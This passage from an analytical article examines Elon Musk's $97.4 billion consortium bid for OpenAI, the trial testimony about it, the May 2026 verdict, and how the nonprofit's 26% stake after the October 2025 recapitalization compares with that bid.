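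These questions weakened Musk's claim to be defending nonprofit AI more than the claim that his bid was real, because wanting to run OpenAI for profit would have been an ordinary commercial reason to buy it. The evidence about xAI's models also makes the bidders' talk of open-source release less convincing, since Musk was not fully applying that policy at his own company.

### Jared Birchall's testimony

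Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified later that day. According to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*, near the end of his testimony, the Musk lawyer questioning him received a note from a colleague and then asked whether Birchall knew about xAI's bid.

Birchall said that a lawyer working with Musk's team had asked California's attorney general to make sure the nonprofit received proper value for its assets. As he understood it, Altman was negotiating for both the nonprofit and the for-profit and was trying to discount the nonprofit's assets. He said the consortium bid to "create a market bid that would need to be considered by the attorney general". OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge struck this answer because Musk's lawyer had not shown how Birchall knew it. Musk's lawyer then asked about the subject in smaller steps, and Birchall said again that Altman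 had been "on both sides of the table".

On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson asked how much of this Birchall had learned from anyone other than lawyers. Birchall said he would find that hard to untangle. Wilson moved to strike all of Birchall's testimony about the bid, and the judge sent the jury home early to hear the argument.

Gonzalez Rogers herself then questioned Birchall. He said he did not remember discussing the bid with Musk or with Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate and former OpenAI director. He had called prospective investors to ask whether they wanted to join, but he gave them no figure beyond the total price and then referred them to lawyers. He said he got that price from the legal team, not from Musk, but could not remember who had chosen it. He also could not recall anyone besides Toberoff producing an analysis to support it. As far as he knew, nobody in the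 consortium had internal OpenAI documents.

The judge said she was "still struggling" to see how he could have discussed raising that much money and not remember the conversations even in general terms. When he explained that Musk's circle had longstanding relationships with the investors, she said he must have been very convincing then, but was "not very convincing today".

She also asked whether any lawyer had told him that the bid was part of the litigation. Birchall said no and called it strictly a business deal. This answer created a problem for Musk's lawyers because, according to The Verge, one of them, Steven Molo, had blocked questions about the bid at a deposition by citing attorney-client privilege. That privilege protects confidential legal advice but not ordinary business negotiations. Musk had also defended the offer as protected political activity when he tried to have the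 counterclaims dismissed. A bid can be both a business proposal and a way to influence officials, but Musk's side stressed whichever description was more useful at the time.

Reporters differed on how the bid came up at trial. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, wrote that Musk's lawyers had let in evidence about it by failing to object to a document during Musk's cross-examination. The Verge emphasized the note. Both may be right, since OpenAI had raised the bid with Musk before his own lawyers raised it with Birchall. When the judge asked who had written the note, Toberoff eventually admitted that he had, after a colleague attributed it to a junior lawyer.

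On 1 May the judge said she would strike Birchall's testimony on the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it, Swift (2026) reported. According to Atkins (2026), she also criticized Toberoff for eliciting "waste of time" testimony and told him not to "throw young lawyers under the bus".

A jury must disregard testimony that a judge strikes. The ruling meant that Birchall was not a competent witness to the bid's purpose, not that he lied or that his explanation was wrong. His explanation matches Toberoff's January 2025 letter asking the attorneys general for an auction. That letter is better evidence than Birchall's testimony, which may repeat what Toberoff had told him.

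Birchall called investors himself. Taken at face value, his answers suggest that the consortium recruited members by giving them a headline price and little or no financial analysis, and that the price came from the lawyers suing OpenAI. That fits OpenAI's account of a hastily prepared bid. His answers do not settle whether Musk would have gone through with the purchase, because Birchall could not say what Musk intended and the lawyers may have done work that Birchall never saw.

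### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline and did not decide whether the alleged wrongdoing had occurred.

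The verdict therefore decided nothing about the bid. The deadline depended on events years before it. Microsoft's lawyer, for example, had confronted Musk with his September 2020 post that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk had already filed his lawsuit when the consortium made its offer in February 2025.

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The Decoder described him in its headline as already appealing, but its article reported only that he planned to, and it is unclear whether he has filed. In federal court, a party usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim, including counterclaims, unless the judge permits an earlier appeal. If Musk appeals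 the verdict, the main issue will be whether he sued in time, so the appeals court would have little reason to examine the bid.

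## What the nonprofit received in October 2025, compared with the bid

On 5 May 2025, less than three months after the board refused the bid, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, dropping the most disputed part of its conversion plan. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would still exchange its profit rights for ordinary shares, in an amount "supported by independent financial advisors". Altman told employees that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler".

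Bret Taylor attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credited "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and neither Taylor nor the department mentioned the bid. The consortium's deadline, five days away, probably put no pressure on OpenAI because the board's refusal had already ended the offer.

### Musk's condition for withdrawing

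OpenAI had now met roughly half of Musk's condition for withdrawing the bid, which was that it halt the conversion and take the charity's assets off the market. The nonprofit would keep control, but it would still give up its profit rights at an unannounced price. Musk's offer was also no longer open.

Toberoff said the same day that the lawsuit would continue. He objected that OpenAI would still develop closed-source AI for the benefit of Altman, investors and Microsoft (Hu and Tong, 2025, *Elon Musk to go ahead with lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also objected to the nonprofit's "sharply reduced ownership stake". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that continuing the lawsuit proved it had always been "a bad-faith attempt to slow us down". But Musk had first sued ten months before OpenAI published the conversion plan, so changing the plan could not have settled the whole dispute.

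"Sharply reduced" is hard to check because the nonprofit had never owned a fixed percentage. OpenAI explained to Bonta on 15 May that the nonprofit had a right to profits above the caps and also held a capped stake, which it had received in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the for-profit.

### The terms of the recapitalization

On 11 September 2025, OpenAI said the nonprofit's new shareholding would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). That figure is just above the consortium's $97.4 billion bid, which may be a coincidence.

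OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

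The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. The nonprofit gets these shares only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that threshold. After a tenfold rise, OpenAI would be worth at least $5 trillion. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" if the price passes that threshold but doesn't give an amount.

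The nonprofit controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create other shares that vote on directors. The memorandum's wording would apparently let the nonprofit sell its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

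### What the attorneys general required

Bonta and Jennings each agreed not to object, on conditions mostly about control and safety. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.

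One condition requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This access is worth money, but nobody has estimated how much.

The attorneys general published very little about the value of the stake. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal and said one of her aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, but none of the commitments she announced concerns the size of the stake. Bonta's agreement rested on the recapitalization being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. He relied "expressly and solely" on information and assurances from OpenAI, so the deal's fairness was more an assumption behind his decision than his own finding.

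Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Toberoff said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct "through a hastily arranged deal". OpenAI gave California notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October, and the memorandum is dated 27 October. That was quick, but Jennings had been reviewing the restructuring for more than a year. The trial did not test either attorney general's decision, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded both decisions from evidence because nobody from the two offices would be there for cross-examination.

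### Whether the bid affected the outcome

Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's announcement mentions the bid, and none of the documents discussed here from OpenAI or the attorneys general shows that the bid affected the outcome.

The size of the nonprofit's stake suggests that the bid had little effect on what it received. Four months before the bid, the reported plan was to give the nonprofit at least 25% of OpenAI, and it got 26%. The value of the stake grew from $37.5 billion to $130 billion mainly because investors' valuation of OpenAI had more than tripled.

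Some evidence suggests that the nonprofit's terms improved after the bid. The 25% was supposed to pay for everything the nonprofit gave up, including control, but in October 2025 it got about the same share and kept control. The roughly $30 billion reported shortly before the bid would have been only 12% of a company worth $260 billion. If that figure was accurate, the nonprofit's share more than doubled after the bid. The bid may have made it harder for the attorneys general to accept a low figure, but Jennings had already raised the question of fair payment before Musk made his offer.

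### The stake in dollars

A 26% stake is worth more than the consortium's $97.375 billion bid only if the whole company is worth more than about $375 billion. At the $260 billion valuation under discussion in February 2025, the stake would have been worth $68 billion, well below the bid.

The New York Times, which had obtained the nonprofit's tax filing, reported on 1 December 2026 that the nonprofit had valued its holding at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025 (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The total consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The second amount is much less certain because the warrant could prove worthless.

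In early 2026 a new funding round raised the value of the nonprofit's stake to more than $180 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors were valuing the company at $1.25 trillion by November.

The nonprofit's current percentage stake is harder to establish. An anonymous website, *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), puts it at 25.8%, worth $220 billion at OpenAI's April 2026 valuation of $852 billion, but I would not rely on this estimate.

 

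The site wrongly dates the release of two 2025 models to early 2026, and its percentage is hard to reconcile with the size of the round. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, about 14% of the company at that valuation. If the nonprofit bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%. A stake that size would have been worth about $190 billion, which is more consistent with OpenAI's own figure.

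| Date | Value of the company | Nonprofit's holding | Multiple of the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (if it had held 26%) | $260 billion | $68 billion | 0.7 |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion | 1.3 |
| 31 December 2025, shares only | about $540 billion (implied) | $140 billion | 1.4 |
| 31 December 2025, with share rights | about $540 billion (implied) | $167 billion | 1.7 |
| November 2026 (estimate, at 22%) | $1.25 trillion | $275 billion | 2.8 |

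Dilution also moves the break-even point. At 22%, the company has to be worth about $443 billion for the stake to match the bid.

### Cash, control and timing

The consortium offered cash, while the nonprofit holds shares in a company that does not plan to list on a stock exchange until 2027. The nonprofit can probably sell some shares privately, but trying to sell a large part of the holding at once would push the price down. Appraisers usually discount shares that are hard to sell. A 25% discount would reduce the holding's October 2025 value from $130 billion to $97.5 billion, almost exactly what the consortium bid.

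The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during the year. It has since promised far more, starting with $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI risks, according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). It will have to turn shares into cash to pay for most of that, whereas the consortium offered cash, although that cash was never certain.

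The consortium bid for both control and the profit rights, while in October 2025 the nonprofit gave up only the profit rights. If the nonprofit still has real control, the recapitalization was better for it than the table suggests.

The difference in timing, however, makes the bid look worse by comparison. OpenAI's value nearly doubled in the more than eight months between the bid and the recapitalization, and the directors could not have known in February that it would. The nonprofit could also have invested the $97.4 billion in cash, although it would have needed a gain of about a third to reach $130 billion by October, and ordinary investments rarely grow that fast. The $500 billion valuation was for an OpenAI run by its own managers, which investors expected to restructure. Nobody knows what the business would have been worth under xAI.

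### The case that the charity was underpaid

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz accepts that the final deal was much better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, but compares it to talking a mugger down from taking all of your money to taking half.

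His argument depends on the profit caps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investors and employees could have collected $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules. With 26% it would receive $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have had nothing from above the caps, whereas 26% would bring it $260 billion. The old and new rules give the same result at about $1.35 trillion. (This leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake, which would make the old rules look somewhat better.)

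The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have gained if OpenAI became enormously successful, in exchange for a larger share if OpenAI was moderately successful. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* calls this an "enormous loss on the profit caps", only slightly offset by the warrant, but counts the governance terms as a relative win. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely enormous success was, a possibility OpenAI had allowed for when it set the caps in 2019.

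Altman answered in his May letter that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition makes the largest payouts less likely. OpenAI adds that independent financial advisors counseled the nonprofit's board and that the directors approved the terms unanimously, but it does not explain how the advisors arrived at 26%. It also says the warrant positions the nonprofit to be the largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. That claim depends heavily on the warrant, because Microsoft started with a slightly larger stake.

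Mowshowitz's reasoning counts at least as strongly against the consortium's bid. Half of a company worth $260 billion is $130 billion, so by his standard $97.4 billion was too low even in February 2025, and the consortium would also have taken control.

### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 arguably supports Weissman's point.

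Seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, were also to sit on the company's board when the recapitalization closed. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance, but it also means that the directors who are supposed to supervise the company's board are mostly supervising themselves. The attorneys general required only that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving solely on the nonprofit's board.

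Musk's lawyer Steven Molo combined the complaints about money and control in his closing argument on 14 May 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said the nonprofit was only nominally in charge, had hired employees just a month before the trial and mainly made grants instead of doing AI research. He responded to the point that the nonprofit was now very rich by saying that a bank robber cannot defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind.

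The comparison holds only if OpenAI took something unlawfully, which the jury never decided. But Molo was right that a large holding does not prove a fair exchange. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that Musk had attached no restrictions to his donations and that OpenAI's leaders had never committed to keep the business a nonprofit. Those points defend against Musk's claims but don't settle whether 26% was enough.

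Musk had asked for as much as $134 billion to go to the nonprofit. His expert had attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions and used that range to calculate what OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained, not how much the recapitalization had underpaid the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's directors can also give up control in the future, since the California memorandum lets them decide whether to keep the Class N shares. They must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The memorandum gives him no express veto, but he keeps his general powers over charitable assets and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the deal.
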